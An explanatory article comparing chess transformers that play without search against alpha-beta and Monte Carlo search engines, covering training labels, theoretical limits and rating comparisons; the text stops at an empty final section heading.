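# Chess transformers that play without search compared with search engines of similar strength

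## How chess programs choose a move with and without search

For most of the field's history, strong chess engines (programs that play chess) have shared one design. They generate positions that could arise over the next several moves, score each one, and work back from the scores to a move. Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play* (2026), traces this design to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. IBM's Deep Blue used it to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the open-source engine Stockfish uses a much refined version today.

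A chess program can play strongly without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, trained to predict the scores that Stockfish gives to moves. The program runs the network on the current position and plays the move with the highest predicted score. It doesn't calculate the opponent's possible replies, yet it earned a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that normally uses search, also has networks that can play without it in much the same way.

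A transformer that plays without search and a search engine can be about equally strong even though they choose moves in very different ways. This difference may affect the blunders each one makes, how reliably it converts a winning position, and how well it plays in positions unlike anything in its training.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

Take a position in which White has two legal moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each.

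```
              White to move
             /             \
           A                 B
     Black to move     Black to move
        /     \           /     \
      A1      A2        B1      B2
      +3      +6        -5      +9
```

Each position in the tree is a node. Each move by one side is a ply, so this tree is two plies deep (chess players count White's move and Black's reply together as one move). The numbers at the bottom are evaluations in pawns from White's side, so +3 means White's position is about as good as being three pawns ahead. Engines usually report evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. To convert centipawns into a winning chance, Ruoss and colleagues use a formula from the chess site Lichess, 100/(1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)), which makes a one-pawn advantage worth 59% and a three-pawn advantage 75%.

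White wants a high number and Black a low one, and Black moves last. After A, Black will pick A1, so A is worth 3. After B, Black will pick B1, so B is worth −5. White therefore plays A. This method, called minimax, works up from the bottom of the tree, taking the minimum wherever Black is to move and the maximum wherever White is. The best position for White in the tree, the +9, comes after B, but it doesn't affect the choice because White cannot make Black go there.

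The main difficulty with searching the tree is its size, which grows exponentially with depth. If every position has *w* legal moves, a search *d* plies deep ends in *w*^*d* positions. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average, so a four-ply search ends in about 810,000 positions and a six-ply search in about 729 million.

Alpha-beta reaches the same answer as minimax from fewer positions. It carries two numbers through the tree: alpha, the score White is already sure of, and beta, the score to which Black can already hold White. They start at minus and plus infinity. On the tree above it runs like this:

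1. The program follows A to A1 and reads +3. Black can hold White to 3 here, so beta at this node falls to 3.
2. It reads A2, +6. Black would not choose that, so A keeps the value 3.
3. Back at the top, White is now sure of 3, and alpha rises to 3.
4. The program follows B to B1 and reads −5. Beta at this node falls to −5, which is below alpha.
5. It stops there and never looks at B2. Black already has a reply that makes B worse than A, and no value at B2, however high or low, could bring White back to B.

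Programmers call the fifth step a cutoff. It depends on luck or good judgment in ordering the moves. If the program had started with B, it would have examined both of Black's replies and found only that White could be sure of −5. It would then have had to examine both replies to A, making four positions instead of three.

According to Plaat, if alpha-beta always tries the best move first, it needs to examine only *w*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *w*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1 positions at the bottom of the tree, where *w* is the number of moves in each position, *d* is the depth in plies, and the brackets round *d*/2 up and down. For 30 moves and four plies, that is 1,799 positions instead of 810,000. With this ordering, the same effort searches roughly twice as deep. With the worst ordering, alpha-beta saves nothing, so engines put a lot of work into ordering moves well. They search to depth one, then two, then three, each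 time first trying the moves that came out best in the previous search. Plaat reports that in strong programs the first move tried is the best one at more than 90% of nodes.

A chess program can score a position without searching, but that score is a poor guide to a position in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken a knight with the queen, a count of the pieces puts White ahead even if Black can take the queen on the next move. Stockfish therefore follows captures to their end before it scores a position, a step known as quiescence search.

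Alpha-beta engines such as Stockfish also take shortcuts that are not part of alpha-beta itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several in the 2016 version of Stockfish. For instance, it searched unpromising moves less deeply and dropped some lines on the assumption that passing the turn would be worse than any real move. Unlike alpha-beta cutoffs, which never change the result of a search, these shortcuts rest on rules of thumb and occasionally do change it, so even a deep alpha-beta engine may miss something within its nominal depth.

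### Monte Carlo tree search

The same paper introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that uses a different kind of search, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's design. Both rely on a neural network with two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability. The value output estimates the expected result, from −1 (a loss for the side to move) to 1 (a win), with 0 for a draw. People often call these the policy network and the value network, though the two usually share most of their layers.

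MCTS grows the tree one position at a time instead of searching every line to a set depth. Each round of growth is called a simulation and has four phases. For every move in the tree, the program stores four numbers, which *AlphaViT* (2024), a paper on a related game-playing network, lists as the visit count *N*, the total value *W*, the average value *Q* = *W*/*N*, and the probability *P* that the policy output assigned to the move.

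Selection comes first. From the current position the program walks down the tree, and at each node it takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1 + N}$$

where *N*<sub>parent</sub> is the number of visits to the node it is standing on and *c* is a constant. This is the PUCT rule, which *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) credits to Rosin in 2011, with later refinements by Silver's group. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves to which the network gave a high probability, and it shrinks each time the program visits the move, so that neglected moves eventually get a turn.

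When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it (expansion) and runs the network on it (evaluation). Finally, it carries the new value back up the path to the top of the tree (backup), adding one to each visit count and updating each average. The value changes sign at every ply because what is good for White is bad for Black.

The small tree above can illustrate this, with its evaluations divided by ten to fit the new scale, so that A1, A2, B1 and B2 become 0.3, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.9. In this example, the policy output gives A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.6. The value output gives White 0.4 in the position just after A and 0.5 in the position just after B. The value is too high for B, which loses to B1. Black's replies A1 and B1 each have a probability of 0.7, *c* is 1, and a move without visits is given an average of 0, as in AlphaZero. The program has already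 run the network once on the starting position, so that position has one visit. All values in the table are from White's side.

| Simulation | PUCT score of A | PUCT score of B | Path taken | Value found | Visits to A and B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | B | 0.5 | 0 and 1 | none, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.92 | B, B1 | −0.5 | 0 and 2 | none, 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | A | 0.4 | 1 and 2 | 0.40, 0.00 |
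| 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | A, A1 | 0.3 | 2 and 2 | 0.35, 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.45 | A, A2 | 0.6 | 3 and 2 | 0.43, 0.00 |

The first simulation tries B because the network rates it highly. The second finds Black's strong reply, which lowers B's average to zero, so the next three simulations try A. If the program has to move now, it plays A, the move with the most visits. It chooses by visits because a high average can come from a single mistaken evaluation, while a move gets many visits only if its average stays relatively high over repeated simulations.

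A real search runs far longer. AlphaZero used 800 simulations for each move of its training games. Engines also adjust the rule. AlphaZero's *c* grows slowly as visits accumulate. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains that Leela starts an unvisited move below its parent's average instead of at zero, because moves the search has not visited are probably worse. An engine stops searching and makes its move when it reaches its search budget, which is a limit on nodes, simulations or time.

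The last column shows a difference from alpha-beta. Minimax gives A exactly 0.3, because Black will choose A1. MCTS gives it 0.43, because its average still includes the network's first estimate and the poor reply A2. More simulations would bring the average closer to 0.3 as A1 receives more of the visits, but the program never takes a strict minimum. Silver and colleagues see averaging as an advantage because a neural network makes occasional large errors, which tend to cancel out over many positions, while minimax passes the largest error up to the top of the tree. They offer this as an explanation for AlphaZero's success, but their matches against Stockfish do not isolate the effect. Plaat agrees that minimax can amplify noise, but adds that this seldom makes a deeper search give a worse answer in practice.

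In the 2017 matches, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero could manage with far fewer because its network directed the search towards plausible moves. However, this kind of search may miss a good move that the network gives a very low probability, because the search can end before it first visits that move. Pure alpha-beta search examines every reply that could change the result, however odd, but only down to its depth limit.

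### Two ways to move without a search

Take away the tree and keep the network, and there are two simple ways to get a move out of it.

In policy play, the program runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability. In the example, it plays B, because 0.6 is higher than 0.4. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) describes using this rule to test the policy output of the project's networks on chess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move of the solution was the network's first choice.

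In one-ply lookup, the program scores every legal move once and plays the one with the best score. Ruoss and colleagues built two versions. In the first, the program makes each legal move on an internal board, runs a value network on the resulting position, and picks the move whose position is rated worst for the opponent. In the second, the network takes the current position and a candidate move and estimates the chance of winning after that move, called its action-value, so the program doesn't have to set up the next position. With about 30 legal moves, either version evaluates about 30 inputs, while policy play evaluates one. Their strongest player used action-values.

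On the little tree, value lookup also picks B, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. So both searchless methods lose material in a position where both searches play correctly. The example was built to produce this result. If training had left the network with a value of −0.5 for the position after B, the lookup would have rejected B without examining B1 or any other reply. A searchless player relies entirely on the network's estimate already reflecting the consequences of a move.

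One-ply lookup examines every legal move once, so some critics call it a search of depth one rather than searchless. They have a good case for the value-network version, which generates future positions, evaluates them and chooses a move from the results, as minimax does when it stops after a single ply. The label fits the action-value version less well, because it scores each legal move without generating the position that follows. But this version is not always free of lookahead. When the program of Ruoss and colleagues played online, it checked whether its next move would repeat a position for the third time, which is a draw, and replaced the predicted score of any such move with 50%.

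Ruoss and colleagues claim only that their player uses "no explicit search", and their comparison of engines lists value-network lookup as play without search. One reason to classify it this way is that a one-ply lookup never considers the opponent's replies, which account for most of the work in a chess search. Another is that lookup finishes once it has scored every legal move, so more time would not help it. "Searchless player" therefore usually covers any program that moves on a network's direct output and looks at most one move ahead. Policy play avoids any doubt about whether lookup counts as search, because the network judges all the moves in one pass. If lookup beats policy play, some of the gain may come from the extra evaluations used to score thirty moves separately.

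### Amortized and explicit search

Explicit search, which includes alpha-beta and MCTS, generates future positions during play, evaluates them and chooses a move from the results. In amortized search, developers run a very large number of searches in advance and train a network to reproduce the results, so that each move during play needs only a small, fixed amount of computation. The term comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes a large cost by spreading it over many years. Ruoss and colleagues used about 8,864 days of Stockfish computing time to score the moves in their training set.

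Amortized chess programs can also search. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) sort chess programs into classical engines such as Stockfish, neural engines such as AlphaZero and Leela, and searchless networks. They note that recent versions of Stockfish also use a neural network to evaluate positions, while keeping largely the same core search. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish 16 learned its evaluations from those of an earlier Stockfish. AlphaZero's policy output was trained to match the results of AlphaZero's own searches. Both engines therefore store the results of past searches in their weights and search again during play.

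A searchless transformer and an engine that searches tend to differ in their networks as well as in the search, so a difference in play between them could come from either. The designers of an engine tune its network to be fast, because the search will call it thousands or millions of times, which may make it less accurate. The player built by Ruoss and colleagues doesn't search, so they could make its network as large and slow as they liked.

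### Blunders and Elo ratings

A blunder is a move that greatly lowers the player's expected result. Identifying one requires a more reliable evaluation than the player's own, from either a much stronger engine or an endgame tablebase, a database of the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. Researchers choose how large a drop counts as a blunder and which unit to measure it in. By the Lichess formula, a loss of 300 centipawns from an even position cuts the winning chance from 50% to 25%, while the same loss from ten pawns ahead cuts it from 97.5% to 93%. A threshold in centipawns would treat the two alike, so anyone who studies won positions needs to know which unit a researcher used.

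Elo ratings measure overall strength. If a player's opponent has a rating *d* points higher, the player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

with a win worth 1 and a draw ½. Against an opponent rated 200 points higher the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. Over a hundred games that means about 24 points. Only the difference between the two ratings enters the formula, so a rating has a meaning only within a rating pool, the set of opponents who produced it.

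The formula also allows different ways of scoring the 24 points, such as 24 wins and 76 losses, or 10 wins, 28 draws and 62 losses. Similarly, a program that plays excellent moves for most of a game but occasionally blunders a piece can have the same rating as one that is slightly inaccurate throughout.

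## What the training method and a fixed computation lead one to expect

The developers of a searchless player shape its play by choosing what to train the network to predict and how much computation it can do in a single run.

### How ChessBench labels positions

Ruoss and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind trained their networks on a dataset they call ChessBench. They took every position from 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023 and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 then searched for 50 milliseconds to evaluate each position. It also searched for 50 milliseconds on each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion action-values, or about 29 per position.

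The labels are win percentages, which the researchers calculated from Stockfish's evaluations with the Lichess formula given earlier. The formula's curve flattens as a side's advantage grows, so an extra pawn adds 9 percentage points in a level position but less than one when that side is already ten pawns ahead. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of centipawns. The researchers recorded every forced mate as 100%, so a mate in two and a mate in twelve have the same label.

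The networks predict the percentage by giving a probability to each of 128 equal bins between 0% and 100%, each about 0.8 percentage points wide. By the formula, a bin near equality covers eight or nine centipawns, while the top bin covers everything from about 13 pawns ahead to immediate checkmate.

Ordinary classification treats a guess one bin off as no better than a guess a hundred bins off. The final ChessBench networks avoid this with a training loss called HL-Gauss, which spreads each label over about six neighbouring bins in a bell curve. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) tried HL-Gauss on the same data in *Stop Regressing*, and their networks solved more puzzles than networks trained on single-bin labels.

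The program scores a move by averaging the network's predicted distribution. Suppose a sacrifice wins or loses outright depending on a long series of forced moves, and the network puts half its probability near a 100% chance of winning and half near 0%. The average is 50%, so the program will choose a quiet move that scores 60%, even if the sacrifice wins. A search engine can follow the forced moves to determine whether the sacrifice works.

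The input is a text description of the position, padded to 77 characters. It lists the pieces, the side to move, castling rights and a few counters, but no earlier positions. The largest network has 270 million parameters in 16 layers.

Memorizing positions cannot explain much of what these networks do. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the 10,000 test puzzles also appear in the training data. For positions from ordinary games, the overlap is 14.7%, mostly from the opening.

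### Three training targets

Ruoss and colleagues compared three things that a network could learn from this dataset.

| Target | Input | Label | Move the program plays | Labels from 10 million games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | A position and one legal move | Win percentage after the move | The one with the highest predicted value | 15.3 billion |
| State-value | A position | Win percentage of the position | The one that leads to the lowest predicted value for the opponent | 530 million |
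| Best move | A position | The move Stockfish scored highest | The one with the highest probability | 528 million |

Machine-learning researchers usually call the last of these behavioural cloning. In all three cases the program supplies the list of legal moves, so an illegal move is never an option.

To compare the targets, the researchers trained small networks of 9 million parameters on 1 million of the games. They tested the networks on 1,000 puzzles, on positions from new games, and in matches against each other. They repeated the comparison, giving each network exactly 40 million labels. The Elo figures below are relative to the best-move player in the same tournament, with margins of error between 20 and 31 points.

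| Target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State-value | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

A network trained on action-values does much better than one trained on state-values from the same games, but the lead disappears when both have the same number of labels. One million games supply about 1.6 billion action-values and 55 million state-values, because a position has one value and about 29 legal moves. Each kind of label carries much the same information, because the value of a move is the value of the position it leads to, seen from the other side. The action-value network had therefore learned from about 29 times as many Stockfish searches, which seems to account for most of its advantage. It did remain better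 at ranking all the legal moves, which is close to what it was trained to do.

The match results show no sign that the state-value player is weakened by the difference between the positions it trained on and those it scores during play. It learned from positions that arose in human games, but during play it has to score the position after every legal move, including moves that hardly anyone would choose. One might have expected this difference to make it lag even with equal data.

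The best-move player stayed about 250 points behind even with equal data. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that its labels contain too little information. Each label names one move without showing whether the second-best move was almost as good or lost the queen. If several moves tie, the label names one of them arbitrarily. The researchers expect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap, but they did not try it.

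### Better labels, more layers and different positions

Giving Stockfish more time to label the training positions did not measurably improve the small networks. Networks with 9 million parameters solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of the puzzles when Stockfish spent 50, 100, 200 and 500 milliseconds on each label, respectively. With 1,000 puzzles, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way. Networks of this size apparently could not benefit from the better labels. The 270-million-parameter network might have done so, but the researchers ran this test only on the small ones.

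The number of layers bears more directly on search. Each layer works on the output of the one before it, so depth limits how many steps of computation can build on one another. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer might learn to spread a repetitive computation such as search over its layers, in which case a deeper network could look further ahead. They varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same, so deeper networks had narrower layers.

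| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

The gains from adding layers stop at about 16, though the figures are rough. The 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one, which makes little sense as an effect of depth and may mean that a training run went badly. The difference between 8 and 16 layers is within the sampling error, so the gains may have ended at 8. The 32-layer network's narrow layers may also have cancelled out any gain from its extra depth.

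The two larger ChessBench networks have the same width but different depths. The one with 8 layers and 136 million parameters solved 94.5% of the full set of 10,000 puzzles, and the one with 16 layers and 270 million parameters solved 95.4%. Doubling the depth again brought a small gain at most, and some of that gain may come from the additional parameters.

Changing the choice of training positions had a much larger effect than either of these. The researchers had removed duplicates, which made common opening positions far rarer in training than in real games. When they restored the natural frequencies, the share of puzzles solved fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, which they attributed to the loss of variety. A searchless player seems to depend heavily on the range of positions in its training data, and less on how long its teacher searched each one.

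### How BT4 differs

Leela Chess Zero trained its networks on different data. BT4, a transformer that the project dates to February 2024, is used in several of the experiments on searchless play. According to the project's blog post *Transformer Progress*, it has 15 layers and 191 million parameters, which makes it similar in depth to the largest ChessBench network, with somewhat fewer parameters.

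BT4's input is 64 tokens (the units a transformer processes), one for each square. Each token records what is on the square now and what was there in the previous seven positions, along with castling rights, repetitions and the count towards the fifty-move rule. BT4 therefore receives some of the game's history, unlike the ChessBench networks.

The design also builds in some of the geometry of chess. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each token draws on every other token. Because of how chess pieces move, two squares at opposite ends of a diagonal may matter more to each other than two neighbouring squares. BT4 has a module called smolgen that compresses the whole position into a short list of numbers and uses them to adjust the attention between every pair of squares. The Lc0 project estimates that smolgen makes a network play as if it were 50% larger but run 10% slower.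 *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the same idea under the name Geometric Attention Bias.

BT4's policy output scores each pair of starting and destination squares. Its value output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. A ChessBench value of 50% could mean a dead draw or a sharp position that either side could win, while BT4's three probabilities can distinguish the two.

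The training labels came from Leela's self-play games, which used MCTS. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, explain that the project trained the policy output to match each move's share of search visits, and the value output to match the game results. In the small search worked through earlier, move A received three visits and move B two. A network trained on that search would learn to give A a probability of 60% and B 40%, even though B loses to a strong reply. A longer search would give B a smaller share, but some visits would always come from exploration. Visit counts therefore measure how much a search examined each move, which is not quite the same as which move is best, and Miłosz and colleagues call them a noisy guide for a player that will not search.

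Visit counts have an advantage over ChessBench's best-move labels because they cover all the moves the search explored in any depth. They resemble the richer labels that Ruoss and colleagues thought would substantially improve their weakest player. But BT4 differs from that player in so many other ways that its success doesn't confirm their explanation for the player's weakness.

Labeling positions by game result introduces errors, because every position from a won game counts as a win for the same side, even if that side was briefly losing. These errors tend to average out over millions of games. A game result can also reflect consequences that appear fifty moves later, far beyond what Stockfish can find in 50 milliseconds.

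Some networks in this family separate the two kinds of label less cleanly. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a related network, CF-240M, whose value outputs also learned to predict the evaluations that the search produced during play. Its dataset held 500 million self-play games of about 200 positions each, in which an earlier Leela-type network had searched 600 nodes for every move.

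### What complexity theory can and cannot rule out

One argument that no transformer could ever play perfect chess without search relies on a 1981 proof by Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein that chess on an *n*-by-*n* board is EXPTIME-complete. This means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and that the time needed for perfect play must grow exponentially as the board gets larger.

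Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called uniform TC⁰, as long as the precision of its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. A circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can solve these problems using threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are on and compare the total with a set number. Intuitively, a transformer processes all its tokens in parallel, which makes it fast to train but leaves few steps that can follow one after another. Merrill and Sabharwal list general planning problems among those that such a transformer cannot solve.

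Every problem in uniform TC⁰ can be solved in polynomial time, but no EXPTIME-complete problem can, so no single transformer of fixed depth can play perfect chess on boards of every size. Running the transformer once for each legal move does not help, because the number of legal moves grows only polynomially.

Neither theorem rules out anything for ordinary chess, because both describe what happens as the input grows without limit, and a real board has 64 squares. The number of positions is finite, so a program could play perfectly without search by looking up the best move in a table, although the table would be far too large to build. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results leave open whether practical transformers can solve hard problems when the input is small.

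The argument also does not distinguish searchless players from search engines. An engine that always stops after a fixed number of nodes does only a polynomial amount of work, so it cannot play perfectly on boards of every size either. The limit does not apply to an engine whose search can grow exponentially with the size of the board, but no engine can search that way in a timed game.

The theory does draw attention to the number of steps a player can take in sequence. MCTS is a long chain of such steps. In the earlier example, the third simulation tried A because the second had just refuted B, and a search of 800 simulations can make hundreds of such corrections. When BT4 plays from its policy output alone, it has to choose a move in 15 layers.

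A twenty-move line of play doesn't necessarily require twenty steps of computation. Chess players can judge whether a king will catch a runaway pawn without playing out the race. They picture a square with one side running from the pawn to the far end of the board, and check whether the king can step inside it. A network may learn many such shortcuts. The fixed number of layers should hurt its play mainly when no shortcut fits and a long line has to be worked out move by move.

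### Why imitation can break down

Another theoretical worry applies to any player that learns by copying an expert. Statistical learning theory usually assumes that a system will face the same mix of examples after training as during it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that imitation violates this assumption, because the learner's own actions affect what it faces next. A mistake may lead it into a situation that the expert never got into, where the training data give it little guidance.

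*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a standard bound on the damage, which it credits to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim \min\{H, \varepsilon H^2\}$$

The left side is the total reward the learner loses relative to the expert. *H* is the number of decisions, and ε is the probability that the learner's choice differs from the expert's at a given decision. The chance of at least one error over *H* decisions is at most εH. After an error, the learner could lose all the remaining reward, which is at most *H*. Multiplying these two bounds gives εH².

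With 40 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 16 points out of 40. If each error lost only the point at stake in that decision, the expected loss would be 0.4 points. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can avoid this growth with the square of *H*.

The formula fits chess badly because it assumes a reward for every decision. A chess game has a single result worth at most one point, so the same reasoning gives a loss of at most εH. The mechanism behind the formula could still apply, since a player without search may drift into positions that its training games did not contain.

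ChessBench offers some protection against this. Its positions come from human games, which are full of mistakes, and Stockfish scored the bad moves as well as the good ones. After making a mistake, a model trained on ChessBench will often face a kind of position that its training covered well.

BT4 is more exposed because its training games came from a player that searched. Miłosz and colleagues argue that BT4 without search is weaker than that player and so reaches a different mix of positions. They tried to correct this by training BT4 further on games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8. This gain is probably an overestimate, because they picked the best of several versions. The difference in positions therefore seems to weaken BT4 only slightly in ordinary games, unless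 a much longer run would have recovered more.

### Four predictions

The labels and the fixed amount of computation lead to four predictions about how a searchless player will differ from a search engine of similar strength.

More thinking time should not improve a searchless player's moves. The largest ChessBench network took an average of 57 milliseconds per position on one of Google's AI chips, and it would choose the same move if given an hour. A search program using the same network may gain from extra time, but measuring how much requires matches.

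A searchless player should make its worst mistakes where the result depends on one long, exact line. The network has few steps to work out the line, and when its prediction is uncertain, averaging gives the critical move a middling score. In ChessBench, the label may also be wrong if the line runs deeper than Stockfish could search in 50 milliseconds. Search engines limited to little computation also miss long lines, so an occasional deep blunder by a searchless player is weak evidence of a difference. In puzzles and game records, the searchless player's errors should increase faster with the length of the line than those of an equally strong search engine.

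A searchless player should play aimlessly when every move looks winning. This applies most clearly to the ChessBench networks, because their training gave a mate in two and a mate in twelve the same label. Tiny errors in the predicted values may therefore decide which winning move the program plays. Since the input contains no earlier positions, the program may also start on one winning plan and switch to another a move later. An engine that searches can identify the shorter mate and play toward it.

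BT4 should play less aimlessly in won positions. Its value labels also don't distinguish a quick win from a slow one, but its policy labels still give some winning moves more weight than others, and its input includes recent positions. If transformers do play aimlessly when they are winning, the cause may be the labels more than the lack of search. A network trained to predict the number of moves to mate might finish its games without trouble.

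A searchless player should lose more strength in unfamiliar positions than a search engine does. An engine generates moves from the rules of chess, which apply in any position, and it can correct a wrong estimate by searching, whereas a searchless player has to act on the estimate as it stands. However, modern engines also evaluate positions with trained networks, so unfamiliar positions should weaken them too. A fair test has to put both kinds of player in the same unfamiliar positions and compare how much strength each loses.

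## Ratings and the problem of matching strength

Testing most of these predictions requires a searchless player and a search engine that are equally strong. Otherwise the comparison mostly measures the gap in strength, because stronger players tend to make fewer mistakes of every kind.

A matched pair is a searchless player and a search engine that score about 50% against each other and about equally well against the same other opponents. The openings, hardware and search budget have to stay fixed, because changing any of them can change the score. Ratings are the usual shortcut for finding such a pair, but they are hard to interpret for searchless players.

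### Three ratings for one network

Ruoss and colleagues report three ratings for their 270-million-parameter network. It earned 2895 in 174 blitz games (only a few minutes per player) against people on Lichess, and 2299 in 228 Lichess games played almost entirely against bots. It also earned 2299 in an internal tournament of 11 programs in which every pair played 400 games.

The two ratings of 2299 match because the researchers set the network's tournament rating equal to its rating against bots. A tournament measures only the differences between players' ratings, so the researchers had to choose a reference point for the scale.

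| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Lichess rating against bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | None | 2025 | 2054 |
| Transformer, 136 million | None | 2259 | 2156 |
| Transformer, 270 million | None | 2299 | 2299 |
| Leela's T82 network, policy play | None | 2292 | 2224 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | MCTS | 2470 | Not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Alpha-beta | 2711 | 2713 |
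| Leela with T82, 400 simulations | MCTS | 2858 | 2620 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Alpha-beta | 2935 | 2940 |

The two scales share a starting point, so comparing the other programs' ratings shows how well the scales agree. Both versions of Stockfish have nearly the same rating on each. Leela with search is 238 points lower on Lichess than in the tournament, and the transformer with 136 million parameters is 103 points lower. Leela played only 44 games on Lichess and the transformer 169, so chance could explain part of these differences, but probably not all.

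### The gap between people and bots

The largest network's rating is 596 points higher against people than against bots. Between two players rated on a single scale, a gap that large would give the stronger player an expected score of 97%.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People tend to resign when they are clearly losing, while bots play on, which gives the network more chances to spoil a win. People on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups form nearly separate rating pools. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do.

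The second explanation is about measurement and implies no weakness in the network. The other two describe real faults, and both fit the predictions about searchless play. The researchers do not estimate how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. Entering a search engine of similar strength in both pools would be one way to find out. If its rating also fell by about 600 points against bots, the pools would be the likely cause. But the largest transformer is the only program in the study with a rating against people, so its drop cannot be compared with another program's.

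The Lichess ratings also include some outside help, since the program could consult Stockfish in overwhelmingly won positions.

### Is it a grandmaster?

Ruoss and colleagues describe a blitz rating of 2895 as grandmaster level. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) awards the grandmaster title to players who reach a rating of 2500 in over-the-board games and meet other conditions. Soon after the paper came out, an online critic argued that Lichess ratings run perhaps 200 to 300 points above FIDE ratings. The critic added that people have to seek out a bot to play it, so its opponents may not be typical players. A regular Lichess player disagreed, saying that most grandmasters have blitz ratings of 2600 to 2800 on the site.

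One of the researchers then replied that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only two of its 365 games against people. The critic accepted this and withdrew the main objection, although the team had not published the games.

Such a record shows that the program is very strong at blitz, but it does not give a precise rating. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 98% is rated 676 points above the opposition, and one who scores 99% is rated 798 points above it. Scoring one more point in a hundred games therefore raises the estimate by about 120 Elo.

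The paper limits its claim of grandmaster-level play to games against humans. Miłosz and colleagues write "master" instead of "grandmaster". They note that nearly all the evidence from searchless networks' games against people comes from blitz on Lichess. The one other reported result is a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. No one has tested these networks at classical time controls, where a game can last several hours. The time control matters because extra thinking time helps people but not a searchless player. The evidence therefore supports a claim of grandmaster level only in online blitz.

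Later papers have sometimes dropped that qualification. Dionisopoulos and colleagues list the transformer's 2895 alongside ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. The Stockfish and Leela ratings come from the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which rate engines on their games against other engines. The 757-point difference between Stockfish and the transformer therefore does not predict how a match between them would go.

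Another dispute was over whether the transformer was the strongest searchless player. The Leela Chess Zero project tested its own networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800 and compared the results with scores from the DeepMind paper. Its newest networks did clearly better than the 270-million-parameter transformer, and BT4 solved more puzzles by policy play than the transformer did by one-ply lookup. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an older Leela network using value lookup also finished ahead of the transformer, with a rating of 2418.

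However, puzzle scores are a poor way to find a pair matched in strength. In the study by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's T82 network, using policy play, solved 88.6% of the puzzles and the largest transformer solved 95.4%, but their tournament ratings were only seven points apart. Miłosz and colleagues found an even larger mismatch when they trained a version of BT4 further on puzzles alone. It made the biggest tactical gains in their study, but its playing strength fell by roughly 260 Elo.

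### The founding tournament has no matched pair

No search engine in the tournament had a rating close to the largest transformer's. The nearest was AlphaZero with 400 simulations, which was rated 171 points higher. The transformer's expected score at that gap is about 27%. Its expected score is about 9% against the weaker version of Stockfish and about 4% against Leela with search. The program closest in rating was Leela's policy player, at 2292, which also plays without search.

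If the transformer blundered more often than AlphaZero in these games, the 171-point gap alone might explain it. The programs also differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive. Ruoss and colleagues say they included the other engines to put their results in context, and that comparisons between the programs come with many caveats.

Giving both players the same thinking time would not make them equally strong. On the same kind of chip, Leela with 400 simulations took about twice as long per position as the largest transformer and was rated 559 points higher.

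### How to weaken a search engine

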